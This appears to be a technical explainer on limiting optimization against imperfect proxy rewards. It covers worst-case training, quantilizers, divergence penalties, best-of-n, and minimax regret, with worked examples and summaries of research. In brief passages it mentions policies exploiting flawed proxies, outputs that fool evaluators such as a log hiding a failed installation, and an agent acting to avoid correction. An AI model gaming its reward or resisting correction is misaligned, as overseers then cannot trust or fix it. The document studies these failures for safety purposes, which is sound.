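Max-min training had a better worst case than the original ORPO in every setting, partly because it used better estimates of the weights. In most settings the researchers had to estimate the weights by training a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and they trained this network for longer than the original ORPO did. ORPO also improved when they gave it the same extra training, and its worst case in the tomato task was then −1.1, which was better than max-min's.

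The worst-case values for max-min are negative in all five settings. The reference policy scores zero under every candidate true reward, so a developer who strictly followed the worst-case rule would have kept the reference policy each time. A perfect solution to the max-min problem could not score below zero, so training fell short of it. The actual true reward still rose in all five settings.

The worst-case values also leave out behaviour that the reference policy never shows. The correlation doesn't restrict the true reward of such behaviour, so a policy that shows it even occasionally has no lower limit on its true reward. Liu and colleagues excluded these cases and reported separately how often they occurred.

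### Choosing r

Liu and colleagues did not measure the correlations in the table, but chose them by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 and looking for the one whose trained policy had the best worst-case result. A higher correlation r shrinks the ambiguity set, so it usually makes the worst case look better for the same policy. The comparison therefore favours high values of r and gives no reason to believe that the true reward is in the chosen set.

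The choice of r mattered a great deal. The paper reports results for all nine values of r in the four settings other than the language model. Only 13 of these 36 results, each averaged over five seeds, showed more true reward than the reference policy. In the traffic simulation, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 did. At r = 0.1, true reward was below the reference level in all four settings, even though a low r should keep the policy close to the reference policy. This again suggests that training did not solve the max-min problem well. However, the policy trained with the selected value of r beat the reference policy in all four settings, and the researchers could select that value without using the true reward.

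Measuring r would fit the rule better, and the paper suggests doing so with a labelled sample and a confidence interval. With 200 labels and a measured correlation of 0.70, the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.76, and a cautious developer would use the lower end, 0.62. This takes far fewer labels than estimating the tail of the error. The sample can still be misleading if it misses rare disasters, and the guarantee no longer holds if the correlation is wrong, just as it doesn't if the angle is wrong.

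### Is the rule too cautious?

The usual complaint about the worst-case rule is that it gives up large, likely gains to avoid unlikely losses. If proxy and true value are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7, exponential weighting raises true value by 0.43 at the worst-case optimum of 0.19 nats, but would raise it by 2.2 at 5 nats. Gui and colleagues found in tests on public data that overoptimization was rare with up to 32 responses per prompt, so a developer who always stopped at n = 3 would usually have given up safe gains. The 26% average loss in the early-stopping experiments also supports this complaint.

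Still, some declines happen very early. In the legal-reasoning run described earlier, accuracy fell while the logged KL was below 0.01 nats, and none of the limits in the table above would have prevented that. The reference policy may also be good enough that a developer has little to gain from optimization and a lot to lose, in which case giving up most of the possible gain can be reasonable.

The ambiguity set almost entirely determines how cautious the rule is. Suppose the developer believes the proxy may overrate any output by up to the same fixed amount. The lowest possible true value of every policy is then its average proxy score minus that amount, so under the worst-case rule the developer should maximize the proxy without limit.

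*Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (Ruan, Chen and Ho, 2023) proves a more general result of this kind. Its set contains all reward distributions within a certain distance of an estimated one, where the distance measures how far rewards must shift to turn one distribution into the other. The worst case equals the estimated reward minus a penalty on the size of the policy's occupancy measure. If the distance counts only the largest change in any single reward, the penalty is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. If it is the straight-line distance, the penalty is larger for policies that concentrate on a few states and actions. Ruan and colleagues prefer sets defined by this kind of distance partly because sets based on divergences between distributions can include unrealistically extreme distributions.

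Liu and colleagues reduce the set by assuming more about the true reward. In their linear version, it is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles, and only the weights, which can't be negative, are unknown. This rules out objectives that match the proxy on ordinary behaviour but fall sharply on rare behaviour for no identifiable reason.

Such an assumption can change the answer. In the normal example, suppose the developer knows that Y, the unknown part of true value, is a particular feature that is independent of the proxy. Weighting outputs by proxy score then leaves the average of that feature unchanged. The guaranteed gain is rt, which keeps growing with pressure, so there is no longer a reason to stop at half a nat.

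In the two simulations where the researchers tested the linear version, it also achieved higher true reward than the general version, at 16.5 against 12.7 in traffic and 3.65 against 1.25 in the pandemic. Its worst case over linear rewards was positive in both, at 0.20 and 0.65, so by this narrower standard the policies were certain to beat the reference policy. But the proxies left out commute time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic, which the true rewards included. When Liu and colleagues recalculated the worst case with the true reward's features, it fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

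## Random selection and divergence penalties as worst-case rules

Developers can also limit optimization pressure without specifying an ambiguity set, by choosing at random among the better outputs or by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Each method exactly solves a worst-case problem for a particular set of possible errors. A developer who picks a penalty weight therefore also picks an ambiguity set, usually without noticing.

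### Quantilizers

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q shrinks it approaches full maximization. To approximate a quantilizer with q = 10%, a developer can draw 100 outputs and pick one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced quantilizing in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI system that maximizes its stock-market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking from a large heap of apples. If one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely to be safe, but a flawed search for the best apple could leave only bad ones to choose from.

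Suppose the proxy may overrate outputs, but the average overrating under the reference policy is at most c. The error X is then a cost that is never negative. A quantilizer makes no output more than 1/q times as likely, so its average cost is at most

Σ π(y)·X(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ π_ref(y)·X(y) ≤ c/q

This holds no matter which outputs the proxy overrates. If the proxy also underrates some outputs, the same limit applies to the overrating alone, and the underrating only helps.

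Taylor also proved that no policy with the same worst-case guarantee gets a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer. If a policy makes some output t times as likely, all of the cost could fall on that output, and the average cost would then be t·c. To guarantee an average cost of at most c/q, a policy must therefore make no output more than 1/q times as likely. Under that cap, a policy gets the highest average proxy score by raising the top-scoring outputs to the limit and giving the rest zero probability, as *when to use quantilization* explains. For this ambiguity set, the worst-case rule therefore always selects a quantilizer, and the developer only has to choose q.

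### Choosing q

If proxy scores are standard normal, the guaranteed true value is the average score of the top fraction q, minus c/q. Lowering the score threshold z raises this guarantee as long as the newly included outputs score above the current guarantee. At the best q, the guarantee therefore equals z, which satisfies c = φ(z) − z·q, where φ is the normal density.

| Average overrating c | Best q | Average proxy score | Highest possible cost, c/q | Guaranteed true value |
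|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 3.02 | 0.30 | 2.72 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 2.32 | 0.38 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

A disaster that causes a loss of 1,000 and happens once in a million outputs gives an expected loss of c = 0.001. Keeping the top 0.33% of outputs raises the disaster rate to at most about 1 in 3,300. If c were 0.1, keeping only the top 1% would give an average proxy score of 2.67 but an expected loss of up to 10.

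The value of c is hard to know. If 1,000 labelled outputs contain no disasters, the disaster rate could still be 0.3%, so if each disaster causes a loss of 1,000, c could be as high as 3. The best q would then be above 99%, which is hardly any optimization.

*Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A language model's reference policy is an obvious candidate, but the guarantee is only useful if that policy's outputs are already safe on average.

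Long tasks are also a problem because an agent that quantilizes each of ten successive actions at q = 10% can make a sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Quantilizing over complete plans avoids this, but complete plans are much harder to sample.

### Setting q from a generalization bound

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) lists as an open question whether a quantilizing agent could set its own threshold. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen proposes calculating the threshold using a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new examples similar to its training data.

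In the proposal, the AI has a fixed probability distribution over possible true objectives. The bound limits the distribution's average error in predicting true value for ordinary behaviour. Gillen measures this error as the negative log of the density the distribution gives the true value, shifted so that it is never negative and can be treated like X above. If a policy makes no behaviour more than 1/q times as likely as it ordinarily is, the average error rises by at most the same factor. The AI considers every true objective that satisfies the bound and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value.

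If we bound the average distance between proxy and true value, the best policy is always a quantilizer. Under Gillen's bound, the best policy is often a quantilizer, but in some toy examples it also drops the very highest-scoring behaviour, because the value estimates there are too noisy. This resembles the Bayesian result that a middling score can be best when the error has a heavy tail.

Gillen considers such bounds fairly easy to get from held-out data. But the usual statistical inequalities require a bounded loss or known tails, and a negative log density can be arbitrarily large. Purely theoretical bounds tend to be loose. One bound Gillen cites puts a digit classifier's error below about 16%, though its estimated error is 1.8%. A loose bound leads to a large q and little optimization.

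One commenter expected that developers would be tempted to optimize a little harder each time and would notice the harm only after crossing a threshold. Gillen replied that calculating q instead of setting it by hand might make it less tempting to change. Another commenter doubted that plans can usually be split into steps without losing the guarantee, and Gillen hoped that approximate splits would be good enough. Gillen also acknowledges that the bound gives little information about situations that never occur in the training data, and that a quantilizer might build a successor that maximizes.

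The most general objection was that almost any way of holding back optimization, including the ordinary KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem. The choice between them should therefore depend on which worst-case problem resembles the one the developer faces.

### The KL penalty as a game against an adversary

The exponential weighting that earlier sections used for the KL penalty follows from a short calculation:

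1. Let Z = E[exp(U/λ)], where E is the average under the reference policy. Let π* be the policy that multiplies each reference probability by exp(U/λ)/Z.
2. For any policy π, the penalized score (average U minus λ·KL(π‖π_ref)) equals λ·log Z − λ·KL(π‖π*). Writing out both KL divergences confirms this.
3. The term λ·log Z is the same for every policy, and KL(π‖π*) is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*.

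We can use the same calculation with the error X in place of U. It shows that the average error under π is at most λ·KL(π‖π_ref) + λ·log E[exp(X/λ)]. If the error satisfies

E[exp(X/λ)] ≤ 1

then its average under π is at most λ·KL(π‖π_ref). An adversary can reach this limit by choosing X = λ·log w, where w is again the weight on each output. The penalized score is therefore exactly the lowest average true value over all errors that satisfy the condition.

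*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proved a general form of this equivalence. For any convex penalty, the best policy under the penalty is also optimal without it for some worst-case reward. The adversary may choose any reward but is penalized for departing from the original. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) turned the adversary's penalty into a strict limit on how it may change the reward. For KL, that limit is the condition above.

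The condition also requires the average error under the reference policy to be zero or less, so the adversary can overrate some outputs only by underrating others. In one of Brekelmans and colleagues' simulations, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal that gives a reward, and loses points for stepping in water. Next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. A proxy that scores outputs too high on average isn't necessarily a problem, because subtracting a constant from every score changes the guarantee but not which policy is chosen.

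Doubling the penalty weight λ doubles every error in the allowed set, and as λ approaches zero the developer trusts the proxy completely. Multiplier preferences, a related rule in economics, instead let the adversary change the probabilities of outcomes, with a penalty proportional to KL divergence.

The guarantee can fail when the real error is outside the set, as in the earlier example with evasive, good and flattering answers. The proxy scores there are 0, 1 and 3. At λ = 1, the adversary's errors are −0.71, 0.29 and 2.29, which make every answer worth 0.71. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, since the agent can't gain by changing its policy once the adversary has chosen these errors. But the real errors are 0, 0 and 5. The average of exp(X/λ) is then about 2.5, above the set's limit of 1, so the guarantee of 0.71 doesn't apply, and the average true value is only 0.46.

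### Squared error and best-of-n

A chi-squared penalty corresponds to a limit on the mean squared error. If the average of X² under the reference policy is at most ε², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E[w·X] ≤ ε·√E[w²] = ε·√(1 + χ²)

An adversary reaches this limit by making the error proportional to w. The correlation-based rules in the previous section use the same divergence.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this inequality to explain why best-of-n can get worse as n grows. They compare a method with some good policy, and call the average of w² for that policy its coverage coefficient, C. A large C means the reference policy rarely produces what the good policy would. For example, a good policy that picks at random from 1% of the reference policy's outputs has C = 100.

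For best-of-n, no weight exceeds n and the weights average 1, so the average of w² is at most n. The average error of the selected output can therefore be as high as about ε√n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall compared with the good policy is at most

R·C/n + ε·√n

where R is the range of true value. With few samples, the developer may not find a good output. With many, the search also finds outputs that the proxy badly overrates.

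For R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the limit is lowest, at 0.19, when n is about 160. At n = 10,000 it is 1, the full range of true value, so it guarantees nothing. The best limit any method could achieve is about ε√C, or 0.03. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot reach this in general, even with the best choice of n.

An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output a weight of max(0, (U − threshold)/β), where U is the output's score on the imperfect objective and β is the strength of the chi-squared penalty. It estimates the threshold from one batch of outputs, then accepts or rejects outputs at random so that the accepted ones follow these weights. Optimization pressure depends on β, and increasing the number of outputs n only makes the sampling match the weights more closely. True value may still fall somewhat as n grows, but it stays above a guaranteed level.

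The same sampling scheme would be impractical for a KL penalty. The chi-squared version needs roughly R/β samples, while the KL version can need exp(R/β). If R/β is 20, the chi-squared version needs about 20 samples and the KL version can need about 485 million. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies an approximation that needs less computation, a softer best-of-n that picks among n outputs with exponential weights. It finds that this smoothing helps most when the proxy is poor.

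Huang and colleagues tested their method with four reward models on three maths and science benchmarks, using Phi-3-Mini as the language model and n = 8,192 for best-of-n. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-n with the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new method by 12.4%.

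The new method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also gave it an advantage by using its best β without tuning n for best-of-n. They point out that answers in these tests are either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n is nearly optimal.

### When only the win rate matters

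Adam Block, who co-wrote that paper, later reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). The later paper measures success by win rate, the chance that an output is truly better than a random output from the reference policy, and measures the proxy's error by the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

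The conclusion changes because a win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing output is. A slightly worse answer and a deleted database both count as one loss. If the developer cares about the size of rare failures, the earlier result applies.

Too large an n harms even win rate. Sriraman and Block therefore penalize only the part of each weight that exceeds a cap M. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy picks at random from the top 1/M of outputs, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/M. In practice, the developer draws N outputs and picks at random from the best N/M. As with InferenceTimePessimism, they can draw more samples without optimizing harder.

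We can derive a simple guarantee from their argument. Measured by the proxy, the top 1/M has a win rate of 1 − 1/(2M). If the proxy misranks a share e of ordinary pairs, the true win rate is lower by at most M·e. With e = 1%, the guaranteed win rate peaks at 86% when M is about 7 and falls to 49% at M = 50.

The highest guarantee is 1 − √(2e), which falls below 50% once the proxy misranks more than one pair in eight. The simulated proxy mentioned earlier ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so its guarantee is below 50%. The bound can be loose by a factor of about two in the error term, so a guarantee below 50% doesn't mean that optimization will do harm.

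Sriraman and Block also prove that a chi-squared penalty can do much worse than the capped version on win rate. They still expect developers who don't need protection against a large n to prefer ordinary best-of-n, because both methods require tuning and otherwise perform similarly.

### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

The methods so far limit the policy as a whole and use no information about which outputs the proxy is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of individual outputs that look unfamiliar. Their method, called caution, works as follows:

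1. Take the internal features that the reward model computes for ordinary outputs of the language model.
2. Train a small network to predict these features.
3. For each new output, subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from the proxy score.
4. Choose the output with the highest adjusted score.

The small network predicts badly on outputs unlike its training examples, so its error measures how unfamiliar an output is. The researchers trained it only on answers to GSM8K problems and tested it on three benchmarks, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model and n up to 512. The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

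| Selection by | GSM8K, best → n = 512 | MATH-500, best → n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best → n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Proxy score and familiarity | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline. The paper reports a 15.5% relative improvement, but this compares caution's best accuracy with the proxy's final accuracy, at n = 512. With both at n = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or about 13%. The paper also describes caution's accuracy as rising steadily with n, although the table shows a small decline.

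On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the proxy worked best. This suggests the proxy was a poor guide there and makes the results weaker evidence for combining the two scores. Part of the benefit may also come from formatting. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the proxy ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. Caution moved it to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the required format.

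Caution about unfamiliar outputs gives up less than a limit on the whole policy if errors are concentrated on those outputs. It does not protect against familiar outputs that fool evaluators, such as a log that hides a failed installation, and it can reject a good answer for being unusual.

### What the choice of divergence assumes

The three penalties differ mainly in how large an error they allow on a rare output. To compare them, we can set each one so that an output with a reference probability of 1% can have an error of at most 1:

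| Method | Condition on the error under the reference policy | Largest error on a 1-in-100 output | Largest error on a 1-in-a-million output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | average overrating at most 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Chi-squared penalty | average of X² at most 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.22 | average of exp(X/λ) at most 1 | 1 | 3 |

A developer who uses a KL penalty assumes that the chance of an error above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x/λ). A power-law error violates this assumption for every λ, so the KL penalty fails under heavy tails. A chi-squared penalty needs only a finite mean squared error, and a quantilizer needs only a finite average error.

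Guarding against larger errors lowers the proxy score achievable at a given KL divergence. If proxy scores follow a standard normal distribution and the divergence is 1.4 nats, exponential weighting raises the average score by 1.67, best-of-10 by 1.54 and a quantilizer by 1.28. The quantilizer's extra protection is wasted if rare outputs can't be much worse than they look.

All three can also be too cautious about harmless errors. Suppose true value and error are independent standard normals, so that more selection always helps. The average overrating is then 0.40. A developer who knows only this figure and the distribution of proxy scores would keep the top 40%, for an average true value of 0.69, whereas keeping the top 0.11% would give 2.4. The adversary in these problems may put the error on whichever outputs the policy favours. A developer with evidence that real errors don't behave this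 way can justify optimizing harder than any of these penalties would allow.

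## The minimax regret rule: limit the largest missed gain

The worst-case rule does not count gains the developer missed. A developer who follows it stops at n = 3, even if the proxy turns out to be sturdy and n = 1,400 would have more than doubled the gain. The minimax regret rule counts these missed gains, called regret, as losses and selects the pressure with the smallest maximum regret over the ambiguity set.

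*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) traces the rule to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage suggested the rule but did not endorse it, according to *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012). His better-known work, from 1954, gives axioms under which people must act as if they were maximizing an expected value.

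### Deriving the choice in the running example

In the running example the gain is αd − βd², and the best possible gain for a given β is α²/(4β). The regret is the difference:

α²/(4β) − αd + βd² = β(d − α/(2β))²

For any fixed d, the missed gain is a convex function of β, so it is largest at one end of the range of β. The rule therefore gives the same d whether β can take only the values 0.2 and 0.8 or any value from 0.2 to 0.8.

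Between the two ideal pressures, 0.625 and 2.5, raising d reduces the regret if the proxy is sturdy and increases it if the proxy is fragile. The largest regret is smallest where the two are equal. Taking square roots of both regrets gives

√β_low·(α/(2β_low) − d) = √β_high·(d − α/(2β_high))

and solving for d gives

d = α/(2√(β_low·β_high))

With β_low = 0.2 and β_high = 0.8, the rule gives d = 1.25, or n of about 12. A sturdy proxy then yields a gain of 0.94 out of a possible 1.25, and a fragile one yields 0 out of a possible 0.3125. The regret is 0.3125 in both cases.

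| Rule | d | n | Gain if β = 0.2 | Gain if β = 0.8 | Regret if β = 0.2 | Regret if β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.625 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Bayesian, even odds | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Minimax regret | 1.25 | 12 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

For any two values of β, minimax regret leads to more pressure than the Bayesian rule with even odds. The Bayesian formula divides α by twice the ordinary average of the two values, while the minimax regret formula divides α by twice their geometric mean, which is smaller.

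A Bayesian developer would also choose d = 1.25 if their average β were 0.4, which means a probability of one third that the proxy is fragile. This prior is the least favourable for regret and the one under which learning β would be worth the most. Learning β is worth 0.3125 under this prior, exactly the minimax regret, compared with 0.28 at even odds. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version of this equality for a finite number of possible environments, provided the decision maker may randomize. For the worst-case rule, the least favourable prior in this example was certainty that the proxy is fragile.

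### How much harm the rule allows

The fragile proxy's gain is zero at n = 12 only because 0.8 is four times 0.2. If the two values differ by a larger factor, the minimax regret choice makes the model worse than the reference policy when the proxy is fragile. For example, with β of 0.2 and 3.2, d is 0.625, and the gain is 0.55 if the proxy is sturdy and −0.625 if it is fragile.

Under the minimax regret rule, true value never falls below the reference policy's by more than the biggest gain available under any error model, which is 1.25 here. That gain is the maximum regret from leaving the model alone, and the minimax regret choice cannot have a larger maximum regret. The fragile proxy's loss approaches 1.25 as β_high grows.

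A more optimistic error model can also lead the developer to optimize harder. Changing the sturdy proxy's β from 0.2 to 0.1 made no difference under the worst-case rule, but under minimax regret it raises n from 12 to about 62, and the fragile proxy's gain falls to −0.73. If β could be zero, as with independent normal errors, the possible gain is unlimited, so every choice of n has unlimited regret. Capping n restores an answer, but one that depends on the cap. With n capped at 60,000 and β either 0 or 0.8, the developer would choose an n of about 95 and lose 0.96 if the proxy is fragile.

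### Guaranteeing a share of the ideal gain

A developer can avoid this harm by measuring regret as a proportion. The aim is then to guarantee the largest possible share of the ideal gain. If x = βd/α, the share is

(αd − βd²)/(α²/(4β)) = 4x(1 − x)

This is highest at x = 1/2 and falls equally on both sides. The lowest share is therefore as high as possible when the x for β_low and the x for β_high add up to 1, which gives

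d = α/(β_low + β_high)

In the running example d is 1, or n of about 6. Depending on β, the developer gets 0.80 of a possible 1.25 or 0.20 of a possible 0.3125, which is 64% in both cases. The Bayesian rule at even odds gives the same pressure, and the formulas show that this is true whenever β has two possible values. A developer who distrusts even odds could still defend the choice because it guarantees 64% of the possible gain under either value.

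Some pressure always gives a positive share under both values of β, so the chosen pressure never lowers true value below that of the reference policy. With β of 0.2 and 3.2, d falls to 0.29, and the gains are 0.28 and 0.02. The guaranteed share is only 22%. Best-of-2 applies more pressure than this, so the developer would need a gentler method, such as a KL penalty. The share is undefined if no amount of optimization helps under one of the error models.

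### Where the worst-case rule goes wrong

Suppose option A yields 0 in both of two situations, and option B yields 100 in one and −1 in the other. The worst-case rule selects A to avoid losing 1. Minimax regret selects B, because B's largest regret is 1 and A's is 100. Dennis and colleagues use this example to introduce a theorem about tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. The theorem assumes that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the differences among successes or among failures, and that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Minimax regret then selects such a policy, because failing where success was possible gives a regret of at least the gap, while this policy's regret is smaller than the gap in every situation.

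The worst-case rule also has trouble when one possibility is that no choice makes a difference. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that if an adversary may choose an environment where every reward is zero, all policies have the same worst case. If we add a third possibility to the running example, that optimization has no effect on true value, the lowest gain is at most zero at every pressure, and the worst-case rule no longer distinguishes between the pressures from n = 1 to n = 12. Regret under the new possibility is zero at every pressure, so the minimax regret choice stays at n = 12.

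Dennis and colleagues tested the difference by training agents to navigate mazes. One network placed the walls and the goal, and two agents tried to reach the goal. The researchers rewarded this network for the difference between the two agents' scores, an estimate of regret. An impossible maze gave it no reward, because neither agent could solve it. When the researchers instead rewarded it for a low score, as under the worst-case rule, it could maximize its reward by making mazes impossible.

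Agents trained on regret reached the goal in 40% of trials in a human-designed labyrinth they had never seen, compared with 10% for agents from worst-case training and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In another difficult maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 50 trials.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret to stop agents from learning a proxy goal. In most training levels of its games, pursuing the proxy goal also achieves the true goal, and only a few levels distinguish the two. In a game about finding cheese, every regret-based method trained agents to follow the true goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, while training on random levels failed. An agent that follows the proxy has high regret on these levels, so a search for high regret selects them more often. The search did so in all but one case, which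 combined a different game with one way of estimating regret. The method needs true scores during training, which a developer with an imperfect proxy may not have.

### Adding and removing options

The oldest objection to the minimax regret rule is that its choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) says that people have recognized this weakness since Savage's 1951 paper, and finds it very common when decision makers use regret.

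The running example has this problem. Suppose the developer's computers can draw at most 12 outputs per prompt. Without this limit, the minimax regret rule selected n = 12. That choice is still available, but the rule now selects n of about 7. The largest possible gain from a sturdy proxy has fallen from 1.25 to 0.94, so the developer can miss less by being cautious. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives another example, in which a player who minimizes regret is indifferent between three of four actions. When one of the three becomes unavailable, the player strictly prefers one of the remaining two to the other.

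Two replies weaken this objection. The first is that an added option can change the choice only if it is strictly better than all the others under at least one error model. In the example, raising the cap from n = 1,400 to n = 60,000 changes nothing, because the extra pressure is worse for both values of β. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that the rule is therefore immune to decoys, which are inferior options that make a similar option look better by comparison.

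The second reply is that the worst-case rule breaks a different axiom, which says that someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) compares the axioms behind the two rules. The economist Jörg Stoye's axioms for minimax expected regret include this one but let preferences depend on the menu. Under the worst-case rule, preferences don't depend on the menu, but they satisfy only a weaker version of the axiom, in which C must be a constant outcome.

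Menu dependence matters more in practice when the available options are likely to change. A developer who plans for n = 12 and then loses access to larger values would want to change the plan, even though it is still feasible. New data can also give the developer a reason to change the plan. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret in which a plan made before seeing the data is still the right choice afterwards. This requires a single probability distribution over the data, so ambiguity remains only about what is still unknown once the data are seen.

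### The scale of the rewards

Regret also depends on the units of true value. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that multiplying a reward function by ten raises a policy's regret from 1 to 10, although the ranking of policies stays the same. This isn't a problem in the running example, where both values of β describe the same true value in the same units, but it becomes one if the developer is unsure what people want, because two candidate objectives may have no common unit.

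If the sturdy and fragile curves belong to two different objectives, the minimax regret choice depends on how each objective is scaled. Multiplying the fragile curve by ten lowers the choice from n = 12 to about 5, while multiplying the sturdy curve by ten raises it to about 62. The Bayesian rule has the same weakness, as Armstrong noted about averaging over objectives.

Dividing regret by the best attainable value would remove the effect of multiplying the rewards by a constant, but not the effect of adding one. Turner therefore divides regret by the difference between the best and worst attainable values, which removes both effects. But very bad options then affect the choice. In the running example, Turner's measure gives n of about 20 when n is limited to 1,400. Raising the limit to 60,000 gives n of about 31, because the fragile proxy's worst result becomes so bad that every other loss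 is small by comparison. If the proxy is fragile, these two choices produce gains of −0.20 and −0.40, respectively.

The version that guarantees a share of the ideal gain avoids this problem because it measures everything from the reference policy, which stays the same when the developer adds worse options. This version is also unaffected by scaling or by adding a constant.

### When the ambiguity set is too large

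Turner also proves that minimax regret can give the developer almost no guidance if the set contains enough possible objectives. Suppose the set contains both a reward function R and its opposite, −R. The best policy for one is the worst for the other. The shares of attainable value that a policy loses under R and −R therefore add up to 1, so every policy loses at least half under one of them. In Turner's illustration, an agent can stay in either of two states, and each of two possible objectives rewards a different state. The agent can do no better than alternate, which loses half the attainable value under each objective.

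Any set that allows every state's reward to vary freely within the same range contains such opposites, so a developer who has learned nothing about the true objective can't get a useful guarantee from this rule. But the proxy usually provides some information. For example, Karwowski and colleagues' sets contain only reward functions within an angle θ of the proxy, which excludes opposites when θ is below 90°.

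Correcting the agent later can help even if the set is very large. Turner considers a supervisor who learns the true objective after t steps and can then give the agent the best policy for it. If the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps, it loses at most 1 − γ^(t+k) of the attainable value, where the discount factor γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, the loss is at most 14%.

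This guarantee fails if an early move is irreversible. If the agent's first step permanently commits it to one of two states, and different objectives favour different states, no policy can avoid the maximum loss under one of the objectives. Turner also calls the assumption of perfect correction unrealistic, since an agent might act to avoid being corrected.

### Why randomizing can help

Suppose the developer has two finished systems, one using n = 3 and one using n = 1,400, and can't build another. The largest regret is 0.68 for the first and 2.81 for the second. If the developer sends each prompt to the second system with probability 19% and to the first otherwise, the average regret is 0.55 whether the proxy is sturdy or fragile. Mixing balances the two regrets because each system is a poor choice under a different error model. The developer draws separately for each prompt, so the average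 over many prompts will be close to these figures. The mixture still lowers average true value by about 0.24 if the proxy is fragile.

Randomizing doesn't help when the developer can set the pressure freely. Regret in the running example is a convex function of d, so a fixed pressure always gives lower regret than varying the pressure around the same average. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) uses the same argument to show that a decision maker with strictly convex regret has a single best choice and gains nothing by randomizing.

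*Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (Guo and Shmaya, 2023) shows that randomizing reduces regret when someone else decides which options to reveal. In the paper's model, a manager can approve one of the projects that a division proposes. The division may hide projects, and its preferences differ from the manager's. For example, one project may be worth 1 to the division and 1/2 to the manager, while another is worth 0 to the division and 1 to the manager.

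If the manager always approves the first project, the division will hide the second, and the manager's regret is 1/2. If the manager always rejects the first project, the regret is again 1/2 when that project is the only one. No deterministic rule can do better. But if the manager approves the first project half the time when the division proposes it alone, and picks either project with equal probability when the division proposes both, the division loses nothing by revealing both. The manager's regret is then 1/4, whether the division has only the first project or both.

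Guo and Shmaya also find the best rule when the division may propose only one project. The manager approves every project worth more than some threshold. Below the threshold, the manager is less likely to approve projects that the division likes more, which removes the division's incentive to hide projects that are better for the manager. This reduces the largest regret below 1/2 only if every project is worth something to the division. If the least a project can be worth to the division is half the most it can be worth, the largest regret falls to 1/3.

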